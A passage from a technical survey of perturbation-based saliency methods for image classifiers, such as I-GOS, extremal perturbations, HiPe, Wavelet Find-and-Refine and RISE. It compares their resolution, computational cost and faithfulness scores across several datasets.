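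The limits on detail can make masks worse at locating objects. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with several labelled objects, the mask hit the right object 37.5% of the time in the pointing game. Ordinary occlusion scored 44.5%, and always choosing the centre of the image scored 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that very small objects produced no clear map, which they attributed to the area and smoothness penalties.

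### Changing the resolution

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, tested how much the mask's resolution matters. Their method, I-GOS, keeps the area and smoothness penalties but replaces the ordinary gradient of the score with an integrated gradient, which averages the gradient at about 20 points between the current mask and one that hides everything. The fully hidden image has a score near zero, so this average tends to point towards a known low score instead of the nearest shallow minimum.

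I-GOS needs about 13 steps per image, or roughly 260 gradient evaluations plus the passes it uses to choose each step's length. On one graphics card with ResNet-50, a full-resolution map took 6.1 seconds, compared with 17.0 for Fong and Vedaldi's method and 61.8 for RISE. Reducing the map to 7 by 7 only cut the time to 5.6 seconds, because nearly all the computation is in the classifier, which always receives a full-size image.

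Qi and colleagues ran both optimisation methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at five resolutions, with these results for ResNet-50.

| Mask grid | Fong and Vedaldi, deletion / insertion | I-GOS, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.042 / 0.585 |
| 112 by 112 | 0.075 / 0.509 | 0.070 / 0.594 |
| 28 by 28 | 0.115 / 0.556 | 0.106 / 0.599 |
| 14 by 14 | 0.156 / 0.596 | 0.139 / 0.639 |
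| 7 by 7 | 0.226 / 0.600 | 0.161 / 0.663 |

As the grid becomes finer, deletion improves and insertion gets worse. Scattered dots would produce this pattern, because removing them lowers the classifier's score, but revealing them on a blurred background doesn't produce a recognisable goldfish. Qi and colleagues therefore use insertion to test for adversarial masks.

The rows are not strictly comparable, however, because each test removes or reveals whole grid cells. Qi and colleagues point out that a coarse map reveals larger pieces of the photograph with more context, which raises the insertion score even if the map is no better. They also ran a stronger comparison on VGG19, holding the resolution fixed and removing one restriction at a time.

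| Version of I-GOS | 224 by 224, deletion / insertion | 28 by 28, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.090 / 0.570 |
| No smoothness penalty | 0.031 / 0.371 | 0.084 / 0.518 |
| No added noise | 0.056 / 0.419 | 0.087 / 0.563 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the insertion score fell by 0.154 at full resolution but only by 0.052 on the 28 by 28 grid, while the deletion score improved slightly at both. The noise that I-GOS adds to the photograph each time it computes a gradient serves a similar purpose to jitter. Removing it lowered the insertion score by 0.105 at full resolution but by almost nothing on the 28 by 28 grid. A small grid therefore provides much of the benefit that the other restrictions provide at full resolution.

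Full-resolution masks are still useful for thin objects. On a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the full-resolution mask with added noise covered the entire legs. Without noise, it covered less of them, perhaps because breaking each leg at one point was enough to lower the score. I-GOS still fails on some images. In one case, the insertion curve stayed flat until almost every pixel had been restored. Qi and colleagues found that the method usually works badly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01.

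*iGOS++* (2020) addresses the poor insertion scores by optimising for deletion and insertion together. A review that covers both methods, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that the insertion score rose from 66% with earlier methods to 73% on a 7 by 7 grid, and from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224.

The difference between coarse and fine masks thus shrank from seven points to one. Some of this improvement is expected because the new objective resembles the insertion test. The result still shows that fine masks can reveal enough for the classifier to recognise the object, so their low insertion scores in the earlier work weren't an unavoidable result of testing small pieces.

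### Extremal perturbations

Even with the smoothness penalty, the size of an optimised mask depends on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the image does not determine what those weights should be. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) instead fix the mask's area and find the mask of that size with the highest class score. They try masks that keep 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and choose the smallest that scores at least as high as the full photograph, which they call an extremal perturbation.

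The area can't be fixed simply by requiring the mask values to add up to the right total. If a mask has ten pixels and should keep 20% of them, ten values of 0.2 have the correct total but keep nothing clearly. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target of eight zeros followed by two ones. The loss is

R = sum of (sorted mask value − target value)²

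The area loss is 1.6 for a mask of ten values of 0.2 (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) and zero for a mask of two ones and eight zeros. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps, so the final mask has almost exactly the required area and few intermediate values.

Sorting the mask values discards their positions, so two ones score the same whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the image. Fong and colleagues instead limit detail by optimising a smaller grid and enlarging it into the mask with max-convolution. Max-convolution places a soft disc at each grid point, scales it by the grid value there, and gives each pixel the highest value among the overlapping discs instead of their sum.

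A row of five values, with a single 1 in the middle, shows how this differs from ordinary smoothing.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian-like average, weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Max-convolution, heights ½, 1, ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Averaging reduces the isolated 1 to ½, so no pixel is fully visible. Max-convolution keeps the 1 and adds a soft border, so it suits the sorted loss, which pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

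Max-convolution also comes with a guarantee about steepness. If the disc's height changes by at most K per pixel, the finished mask m does too. For any two pixels u and v,

|m(u) − m(v)| ≤ K × |u − v|

where |u − v| is the distance between them. Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity. To see why it holds, take the disc that sets the mask's value at u. At v, that same disc can be lower by at most K × |u − v|, and the maximum at v cannot be below it. The same argument works with u and v exchanged. In the example, K is ½, so the mask needs at least two pixels to go from 1 to 0.

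The guarantee limits how sharp an edge can be, but not how many discs the mask contains, so a mask could consist of soft dots scattered across the background if they fit the area limit. In practice, Fong and colleagues use a softened maximum, because an exact one passes the gradient to only one grid value per pixel.

"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" describes its method as free of tunable hyperparameters. The method does remove the need to balance penalties, but someone still has to choose the grid spacing, the width of the discs and the areas to try. The claim that no smaller mask would be enough also depends on gradient descent having found the best mask of each size, and the method tries only a few sizes.

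In the pointing game, extremal perturbations beat RISE in all four tests on the full datasets, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients and a late layer's feature maps, beat extremal perturbations in three of the four.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, VGG16 | PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
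| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

An extremal mask has no single highest pixel, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side. On a 224-pixel image, the blur is about 47 pixels wide at half height, close to the 53 pixels calculated earlier for RISE. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the sharper detail in the original masks was correct.

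Fong and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the masks changed markedly. The masks therefore do more than trace the edges in a photograph, but they could still be adversarial patterns, which also depend on the weights.

In *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024), Singh and Namboodiri optimise a full-size array of values instead of a small grid. They smooth the array with a Gaussian and sharpen the result with a softened version of max-pooling. From this array they make 20 masks of increasing area and optimise their scores together, which removes the need for an area penalty. The smoothing still limits detail, so a low-resolution grid is one of several ways to do so. They tested the method on images 32 pixels wide and did not compare it with and without the smoothing.

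### Detail without smoothing

If the classifier relies on a thin line, a smoothed mask has to include the line's surroundings because it can't change quickly across the image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presents FGVis, which optimises every pixel separately and blocks adversarial patterns inside the network.

*HyenaPixel* (2024) describes FGVis as discarding any gradient that would push an activation layer's output past an upper or lower bound. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for the original photograph, and the bounds are 0 and 3. Hiding pixels can lower its output towards 0, which corresponds to removing evidence. If hiding a pixel would raise the output to 5, the optimiser gets no gradient for that change, because the mask would be creating evidence that wasn't in the photograph.

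This restriction targets the cause more directly than smoothing does, but it requires access to every activation layer and can miss artefacts that stay within the bounds. One way to test for artefacts is to optimise a mask for a class that is plainly absent from the image, such as "tennis ball" in the goldfish photograph. If the defence works, the optimisation should produce no evidence for that class.

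The defence in FGVis has no settings to tune, but *HyenaPixel* added restrictions when reusing the method, including normalising the gradient, keeping the mask between 0 and 1, and adding noise to the image. The resulting maps were smoother and denser for transformers than for classical convolutional networks. Since the procedure was the same, this difference presumably comes from the classifiers, and a heavily smoothed mask could hide it.

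CartoonX, from Kolek and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, limits detail in a different form. It first converts the photograph into wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly patterns of various sizes appear at each position, and then masks the coefficients instead of the pixels. *RW-Net* (2025) gives the objective as

minimise: average distortion of the classifier's output + λ × sum of the mask values

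The average is over random replacements for the hidden coefficients, so a mask that works with only one set of replacements scores badly. The λ term makes the mask sparse, meaning it keeps few coefficients.

A sparse set of wavelet coefficients can still represent a sharp edge. With Haar wavelets, for example, a row of four pixels with values 8, 8, 2, 2 needs only an overall average of 5 and one coarse contrast of 3 between the left and right halves. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would discourage that edge. Kolek and colleagues argue that explanations made of smooth areas with clear edges suit images better than smooth heatmaps, which cannot preserve edges well.

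However, masking coefficients can also create edges. Four pixels with values 8, 8, 8 and 2 have an average of 6.5, a coarse contrast of 1.5, and a fine contrast of 3 within the right half. Removing only the coarse contrast changes the values to 6.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 3.5, which creates an edge between the second and third pixels, although they were originally equal. Comparing the edges in an explanation with those in the photograph would reveal such artefacts, but checking for low distortion of the output would not.

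CartoonX produces its final picture by multiplying the mask by the coefficients of the greyscale photograph and converting the result back to pixels (*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, 2021). The picture's brightness therefore depends on the photograph as well as the mask, so a bright area isn't necessarily more important than a dark one.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) criticises CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret and for lacking a comparison with smooth pixel masks. It proposes ShearletX, which uses shearlets instead of wavelets. Shearlets have a direction as well as a size and position, so a few of them can describe a slanted or curved edge. The paper claims that ShearletX has a clear advantage over smooth pixel masks. CartoonX and ShearletX both still restrict the mask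 by limiting how many patterns it keeps, whereas a small grid limits how fine the patterns can be.

### Masks from a coordinate network

In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) replace the grid with a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value at that pixel. They train a new network for each photograph using Fong and colleagues' sorted-mask loss. Training takes about three minutes. Because one network covers every area, the masks grow more continuously as the area increases than separately optimised masks do.

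They evaluated the masks by precision, the share of a mask that lies inside the object. On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines, precision averaged 0.68, against 0.63 for extremal perturbations and 0.36 for RISE. On PASCAL VOC, which they scored with boxes, precision was 0.44 against 0.46, and the difference was not statistically significant. Precision measures agreement with a person's outline, so neither result shows that the masks are more faithful.

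The masks may be smooth because the network receives each position as a set of waves with only six frequencies, so nearby pixels tend to get similar outputs. Byra and Skibbe also pass the output through a smoothing filter modelled on the one used for extremal perturbations. The network's size cannot explain the smoothness, because the connections between its five hidden layers contain 262,144 weights, more than five times the number of pixels in a 224 × 224-pixel photograph.

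The masks' smoothness probably comes from the design, and the data only help determine where the smooth region goes. Byra and Skibbe trained the network five times per photograph from different random starting weights, and some runs produced plausible masks that did not overlap at all. The masks stayed smooth, but their location varied even though the photograph and classifier were the same each time. Training without the filter, and with more or fewer frequencies, would separate the effects of the filter and the network, but Byra and Skibbe report no such test.

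## How do coarse-to-fine methods find small evidence?

Coarse-to-fine methods test large regions of the image first, then smaller ones only where the larger ones changed the score. They need only the classifier's outputs, while most of the optimised masks in the last section need its gradients. Those masks also have a single resolution across the whole image.

Coarse-to-fine search matters most for large images. In a square image 8,192 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is about 1,170 pixels wide. A defect 64 pixels wide would fill about 0.3% of one cell, so the resulting map could locate it only roughly. Tiling the image with 8-pixel windows would isolate the defect, but it takes 1,024², or about 1.05 million, forward passes, and doubling the image's width and height quadruples that number.

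### HiPe

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, introduced Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe. On the 224-pixel goldfish photograph it works as follows.

1. Divide the photograph into 8 by 8 cells, each 28 pixels wide. The number of cells per side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side, rounded up.
2. Hide each block of 2 by 2 cells in turn by filling it with its own average colour. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 of them, each 56 pixels wide.
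3. If hiding a block lowers the goldfish score, add the drop to every pixel in the block. Ignore any rise.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map so far.
5. Double the number of cells per side and hide only the smaller blocks that contain a pixel at or above the threshold. Repeat from step 3 until the blocks are about 4 pixels wide.

Suppose the map ranges from 0 to 0.90 after the first 49 blocks, so the threshold is 0.45. If 20 of the 225 possible 28-pixel blocks contain a pixel that reaches that threshold, the second round takes 20 passes instead of 225.

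Cooper and colleagues preferred the midpoint to the mean because a single outlier moves the midpoint a long way. On a synthetic input with one small bright spot, the two thresholds gave similar maps, but the midpoint needed fewer masks. However, a strong clue can stop the search from refining a weaker one. If a second clue in the example reached only 0.40, it would remain a blurred area 56 pixels wide.

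Their main comparison used a ResNet-50 and everyday photographs.

| | HiPe | RISE | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image, COCO | 0.94 | 25.87 | 53.4 |
| Pointing game, COCO | 54.6% | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| Pointing game, PASCAL VOC | 85.6% | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Insertion, COCO (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Deletion, COCO (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

HiPe was about 27 times as fast as RISE and scored better on insertion but worse on deletion. The pointing-game figures for the other two methods come from earlier papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little. For example, Fong and colleagues reported 88.9% for their extremal perturbations on PASCAL VOC, not 86.3%.

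HiPe's blocks have hard edges. When Cooper and colleagues tried masks enlarged by bilinear interpolation, as in RISE, performance fell slightly. They suggest that smooth masks may appeal mainly to the human eye. However, they give no figure for the drop, and their average-colour fill may already provide some of the benefit of soft edges.

### Sharing credit down a hierarchy

HiPe measures each block's effect with everything else visible. Two other methods use Shapley values, from game theory. The Shapley value of an image part is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the parts.

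h-Shap, by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, splits a region into quadrants and, as Danese and colleagues describe it, spends 16 passes on each region it splits. That is one pass for every combination of visible and hidden quadrants. It then splits the quadrants with high values in the same way. If either of two quadrants is enough for a score of 1, the one revealed first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5, whereas hiding them one at a time would give both zero.

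PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, splits the image in two, then splits each half, and so on. It estimates Owen values, which are Shapley values averaged only over orderings that keep the members of each group together. Suppose an image has two goldfish in its left half and one in its right, and any one fish is enough for a score of 1. Each fish has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/3. With Owen values, the score is first divided equally between the halves, so the fish on the right gets 0.5 and the two on the left get 0.25 each. These equally useful fish get different values only because of where the hierarchy cuts the image.

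### Wavelet Find-and-Refine

Like HiPe, Wavelet Find-and-Refine divides only the squares whose effect exceeds a threshold. It measures effects by size, regardless of sign, and sets the threshold at a quarter of the largest effect at each level. If hiding four squares produces drops of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 and a rise of 0.18, the threshold is 0.15, and the search divides all but the third square. If we ignore the overlap between its blocks, HiPe would set a threshold of 0.30 and divide only the first.

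Under both rules the largest effect always passes. The search therefore continues down to the smallest squares even if that effect is only noise.

Danese and colleagues give an upper limit on the cost of the search:

passes ≤ 17 + 4 × k × depth

where k is the largest number of squares that the search divides at any level. The 17 passes cover the original image and the first 16 squares, and each division adds four more. On an 8,192-pixel image, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide. Halving that width eight times gives 8 pixels, so the depth is 8.

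| Most squares divided at any level (k) | Search, at most | With the 127 random masks that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 176 |
| 4 | 145 | 272 |
| 16 | 529 | 656 |

Danese and colleagues timed a search on one image 8,192 pixels on a side. It took 176 passes, the fewest possible for a search that reaches 8-pixel squares. Testing every 8-pixel square separately would take about 6,000 times as many.

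The time still grows with image size, because each pass has more pixels to process. A 4,096-pixel image took 1.10 seconds with 208 passes, while the 8,192-pixel image took 5.20 seconds with 176 passes.

Each pixel's search score is a weighted sum of the positive drops from all the tested squares that contain it. The method divides each drop by the square of the region's area and halves it for every level above the smallest square, so the same drop counts 1/32 as much in a square twice as wide. Pixels in small squares with positive scores rank highest in the map. The remaining pixels, which the regression ranks, all get negative values.

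HiPe overlaps its blocks so that evidence on the border of one can lie well inside another. The squares in Wavelet Find-and-Refine don't overlap, so a target at a corner where four squares meet could be split between them at every level. Danese and colleagues tested this by placing targets on or near such corners in 2,048-pixel images. The method's top pixel was still on the target every time, with 201 to 270 passes.

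### Small targets in large images

Danese and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, and their paper is a preprint, so the results still need independent confirmation.

Their main test uses synthetic scenes in which a checkerboard 16 to 256 pixels wide lies among squares with other patterns. They trained small networks to detect the checkerboard and kept only scenes that the networks classified correctly both with and without it. They made the smaller images by cropping the larger ones, so a given checkerboard has the same width in pixels at every image size.

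They then gave several methods about as many passes as Wavelet Find-and-Refine used, which averaged between 175 and 224 depending on the image's width. The table shows the pointing-game scores. Those for the other methods were calculated from the reported differences.

| Image width in pixels | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
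| RISE | 0.978 | 0.819 | 0.733 | 0.512 | 0.250 |
| HiPe | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.499 | 0.306 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.346 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.463 | 0.489 |
| Occlusion | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 0.118 | 0.007 |

At 512 pixels, RISE and HiPe find the target about as often as the new method, and large differences appear only in larger images.

HiPe probably collapses largely because the number of passes is limited. Its formula divides an image 8,192 pixels wide into 13 by 13 cells, which gives 144 overlapping blocks, each about 1,260 pixels wide. Testing these blocks uses 144 of the roughly 195 passes, which leaves only about 50 for all the smaller blocks.

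LIME's score doesn't decline as images get larger, which is harder to explain. KernelSHAP, another regression method, also hides 50 superpixels but scores only 0.001 at 8,192 pixels, so the shape of the regions can't fully explain LIME's result.

More random masks would not necessarily help RISE. On 2,048-pixel industrial photographs and tissue images, the pointing-game scores of RISE, HSIC and KernelSHAP barely changed as the number of passes rose from 512 to 2,048. This suggests that their coarse regions limit them more than sampling noise does.

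The search needed only slightly more passes on larger synthetic images. Each doubling of the width added 4.7 passes on average, close to the four that the formula gives when the search divides one square per level.

The search is responsible for most of the fine detail. When Danese and colleagues removed it and kept the random masks, the pointing-game score on the synthetic scenes fell from 0.997 to 0.665, and the energy share on VisA, the industrial photographs with marked defects, fell from 0.668 to 0.246. When they removed the random masks instead, the synthetic pointing-game score didn't change, but the ranking of the other pixels on VisA got worse.

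### Real defects, tumours and aerial photographs

Real evidence is often larger and less sharply bounded than a checkerboard. On crops from microscope slides of lymph nodes, the top pixel of Wavelet Find-and-Refine landed on a tumour in only 52 to 64% of cases, depending on the crop's size. At 8,192 pixels, where only 20 crops were tested, it scored 0.520, against 0.310 for HiPe and 0.220 for RISE with similar numbers of passes. On these crops, the search divided an average of 3.3 squares at the first level and 27.4 at the deepest, and used an average of 559 passes in total.

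Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the target ranks above a random pixel in the area around it. A random map scores 0.5. On the tumour crops, Wavelet Find-and-Refine averaged 0.684 over all sizes, lower than the 0.752 that Sobol attribution reached with 3,936 passes. This may be because a coarse map can rank the whole of a broad tumour above its surroundings, whereas the search concentrates on the few squares with the largest effects.

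Without a limit on passes, HiPe also did much better than the synthetic results suggest.

| | VisA | Real-IAD, also industrial photographs | Tumour crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median passes, HiPe | 586 | 924.5 | 1,660.5 |
| Median passes, Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 208 | 224 | 356 |
| Pointing game, HiPe | 0.456 | 0.619 | 0.442 |
| Pointing game, Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.660 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| AUROC, HiPe | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.688 |
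| AUROC, Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.684 |

The two methods rank the target against its surroundings about equally well, but HiPe is less likely to put its highest-scoring pixel on the target. Differences in fill don't explain this. When Danese and colleagues gave HiPe and three other methods the same fill as their own method, their method still had a higher pointing-game score in all 12 comparisons, nine of them statistically significant.

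They also applied their search, with the same settings, to an object detector on 20 aerial photographs whose longer sides measured 4,654 to 7,297 pixels. The objects had a median length of 124 pixels. The search's top pixel hit an object in 72% of cases with a median of 310 passes, compared with 47% for LIME with 1,000 passes and 25% for RISE with 4,096. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network, scored 80%, but its AUROC was close to chance because it marked one object and missed others of the same class.

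### Whole slides

A whole digitised tissue slide can be more than 100,000 pixels wide. The classifier in the main slide test cuts the slide into 224-pixel patches, extracts features from each patch and combines these features into a tumour score. The smallest square in the search is therefore one patch.

Here, the fill makes a hidden patch almost uniform in colour, so the classifier's filter for empty background usually discards it. Hiding a patch therefore usually removes it from the input, much like dropping a token from a vision transformer.

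Danese and colleagues measured AUROC on 45 slides with tumours, comparing tumour patches with nearby tissue.

| Method | AUROC | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.993 | 1, with access to gradients |
| Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.949 | 179 (median) |
| h-Shap | 0.922 | 27,968 on the slide they timed |
| Occlusion | 0.625 | 50 |
| RISE | 0.608 | 256 |

Grad-CAM located tumours better than any of the perturbation methods, so the search is useful mainly when the network's internals are unavailable.

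The RISE figure comes from a run with a small budget. In a rerun that aligned every method's masks with the patches, RISE reached 0.784 with 4,096 masks, still well below 0.949.

Wavelet Find-and-Refine's lead over h-Shap is uncertain. h-Shap finished only 31 of the 45 slides within its limit of 40,000 passes, and on those slides the average difference was 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.049. The methods differ much more clearly in compute and in where their maps peak. In the aligned rerun, the highest-ranked patch was at least half tumour on 89% of slides for Wavelet Find-and-Refine and 2% for h-Shap. A method can have a high AUROC and a misplaced peak because this AUROC ignores tissue far from the tumour.

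HiPe needed a median of 88,997 passes per slide across 20 slides. Even among the ten slides without tumours, the number ranged from 13,881 to about 1.7 million, so it is hard to predict how much compute HiPe will need.

A test with a second slide classifier suggests that, besides needing many passes, small windows can rank patches poorly. On ten tumour slides, hiding each patch separately took a median of 18,299 passes and gave an AUROC of only 0.561, while Wavelet Find-and-Refine scored 0.939 with 200 passes. Both methods ranked a tumour patch first on every slide, but the patch-by-patch method ranked the other tumour patches hardly better than chance. Presumably the remaining tumour keeps the score high when one patch is hidden, whereas a large square hides many tumour patches at once.

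### Evidence that a search misses or pays too much for

A coarse-to-fine search can miss evidence inside a large square. Suppose one part of a 2,048-pixel square raises the score by 0.5 and another part lowers it by 0.5. If the effects add, masking the whole square doesn't change the score, so the search never tests its parts separately. Using the absolute value of the effect doesn't help, because the effect is zero.

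Redundant evidence is harder to find at finer levels of the search. Suppose a classifier's score is the highest score of any target in the image, and an image contains two copies of the target that score 5.0 and 4.8. Hiding a square that covers both lowers the score sharply. Once the copies lie in different squares, hiding the first lowers the score by only 0.2, and hiding the second changes nothing. With the relative threshold, the search can still narrow to small squares around the first copy, but it discards the second.

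Danese and colleagues show such a case, in which their search found one of two copies in one image and one of four in another. They also tested trained networks on 2,048-pixel scenes with two or four copies. Wavelet Find-and-Refine, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each found between 29% and 70% of the copies, so methods that don't search from coarse to fine also miss redundant evidence. However, the search never returns to a square it has dropped, and only the coarser regression can still mark what that square contains.

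HiPe has the same limitation because it hides one place at a time. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which removing a microwave and an oven together changes the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Gu and colleagues respond to this problem by testing combinations. Their method CoPAIR merges small regions into coarse groups, shows the classifier each group alone, shortlists the groups that score best and then tests every pair of them. A shortlist of ten groups would give 45 pairs. Showing groups alone suits redundant evidence, since each copy is enough to raise the score. But two parts that work only together could miss the shortlist, because each might score poorly alone. Their method TRACE has no coarse stage. It draws sets of a fixed number of small regions, keeps the sets with the highest scores and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round.

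When evidence is spread across an image, the search mainly needs more passes. With a classifier whose score adds up the targets, the average number of passes on 8,192-pixel images rose from 201 for one target to 772 for 16, and the search still found at least 95% of the targets. If every square at every level met the threshold, the search would need about 1.4 million passes, a third more than tiling the image with 8-pixel windows.

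Wavelet Find-and-Refine stops each search at 2,048 passes, including those for the random masks. As it nears the limit, it divides the squares with the largest effects first, so very diffuse evidence gives a coarser map instead of a longer run. None of the searches on the industrial photographs or tumour crops reached the limit.

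## Which design is more faithful in direct comparisons?

Coarse-to-fine search helps less on an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, because a few dozen tiles already cover the image at a useful scale. Most comparisons at this size test hiding one region at a time against hiding many at once.

### The RISE test of 2018

When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE, they used ImageNet validation images to compare it with a sliding window that was 64 pixels wide and had a stride of 8. They also tested LIME and Grad-CAM.

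| Method | Forward passes | ResNet-50, deletion / insertion | VGG16, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 441 | 0.1421 / 0.6618 | 0.1158 / 0.5917 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.1217 / 0.6940 | 0.1014 / 0.6167 |
| RISE | 8,000 (ResNet-50), 4,000 (VGG16) | 0.1076 / 0.7267 | 0.0980 / 0.6663 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, with access to gradients | 0.1232 / 0.6766 | 0.1087 / 0.6149 |

RISE has the best score on every measure. Its lead over the sliding window is also large compared with the variation caused by its random masks. Over three runs, its deletion score on VGG16 had a standard deviation of 0.0025, and its lead of 0.0178 is about seven times that. Its lead over LIME on the same measure is only 0.0034, which is much less certain.

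RISE used about 18 times as many forward passes as the sliding window on ResNet-50 and 9 times as many on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues tested only one window size, so their comparison doesn't show how well occlusion would do with a similar number of passes. At a stride of 2, the same window would take 6,561 passes but might improve the map very little. Spreading the passes over several window sizes would test occlusion more fairly.

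A method can get much of RISE's advantage over the sliding window without soft edges. LIME also hides many regions at once, but its regions are superpixels with hard edges. With 1,000 passes, it closed between a third and four-fifths of the gap between the window and RISE, depending on the network and the metric. LIME also fits a regression instead of averaging masks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding many regions. A difference in blur is unlikely to explain RISE's lead, since the window and RISE have kernels of similar width.

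### A larger comparison in 2026

Danese and colleagues ran a broader test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. Their version of occlusion hid non-overlapping 32-pixel tiles and took only 50 passes. They used the other methods' published settings, so the number of passes again differs widely between methods.

Besides deletion and insertion, they report μFidelity, the rank correlation between the total attribution of randomly chosen sets of patches and the drop in the score when each set is hidden. Suppose a map assigns total attributions of 5, 3 and 1 to three sets, and hiding them lowers the score by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The map ranks the first two sets in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.5 instead of 1.

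| Method | Passes | ResNet-50, deletion / insertion / μFidelity | VGG16, deletion / insertion / μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0 | 0.152 / 0.352 / −0.050 | 0.090 / 0.239 / −0.043 |
| Blob in the centre | 0 | 0.194 / 0.576 / 0.184 | 0.169 / 0.507 / 0.172 |
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.192 / 0.655 / 0.310 | 0.107 / 0.615 / 0.440 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.130 / 0.736 / 0.382 | 0.115 / 0.675 / 0.386 |
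| LIME | 1,000 | 0.134 / 0.718 / 0.391 | 0.111 / 0.635 / 0.388 |
| Sobol attribution | 3,936 | 0.111 / 0.667 / 0.455 | 0.097 / 0.582 / 0.477 |
| HSIC attribution | 1,536 | 0.109 / 0.674 / 0.448 | 0.100 / 0.604 / 0.470 |
| PartitionSHAP | 5,000 | 0.066 / 0.734 / 0.494 | 0.051 / 0.659 / 0.533 |
| ShapBPT | 1,000 | 0.125 / 0.714 / 0.435 | 0.096 / 0.640 / 0.457 |
| h-Shap | 64 | 0.332 / 0.513 / 0.118 | 0.267 / 0.433 / 0.159 |
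| Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 1,024 | 0.069 / 0.717 / 0.537 | 0.049 / 0.640 / 0.570 |

Scores are comparable only within a study. RISE has a deletion score of 0.130 on ResNet-50 here and 0.1076 in the 2018 test, although both used 8,000 masks. The two tests used different photographs and perhaps different network weights.

### Occlusion against RISE

On ResNet-50, RISE scores better than occlusion on all three measures. On VGG16, occlusion has better deletion (0.107 against 0.115) and μFidelity (0.440 against 0.386) scores, with one-eightieth of the passes. RISE still scores better on insertion, the only measure on which it does so for both networks in both studies.

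The μFidelity gap of 0.054 on VGG16 is unlikely to be sampling error, since Danese and colleagues report that their 95% intervals extend at most 0.02 either side of a score. The deletion gap of 0.008 could much more easily be sampling error.

The smaller tiles may have helped occlusion on VGG16 and hurt it on ResNet-50. In 2018, the 64-pixel window's deletion score was 18% higher than RISE's on VGG16 and 32% higher on ResNet-50. In the 2026 test, the 32-pixel tiles scored 7% lower than RISE on VGG16 but 48% higher on ResNet-50. Perhaps losing one small tile affects ResNet-50 less, so most of the drops in probability are tiny and their order is unreliable. ResNet-50's probability also falls more slowly than VGG16's when the random map sets the order of deletion, which fits this explanation.

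RISE has no clear advantage on a vision transformer either. On ViT-B/16, occlusion had a μFidelity of 0.217 over 1,000 photographs, while RISE had 0.175 over the 250 that Danese and colleagues ran it on. RISE used more masks (4,000), but this did not guarantee a better ranking.

The methods that hide many regions do better on another removal test, ROAD, the variant of deletion that fills removed pixels from their neighbours. Of the seven earlier methods tested on ResNet-50, occlusion had the worst result, at 0.266, and PartitionSHAP had the best, at 0.148.

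Localisation tests can also reverse the order. Danese and colleagues assembled grids of four photographs, following Rao, Böhle and Schiele. On these grids, occlusion put 65.5% of its positive attribution in the correct quarter, while RISE put 28.0% there, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

### When a random map wins

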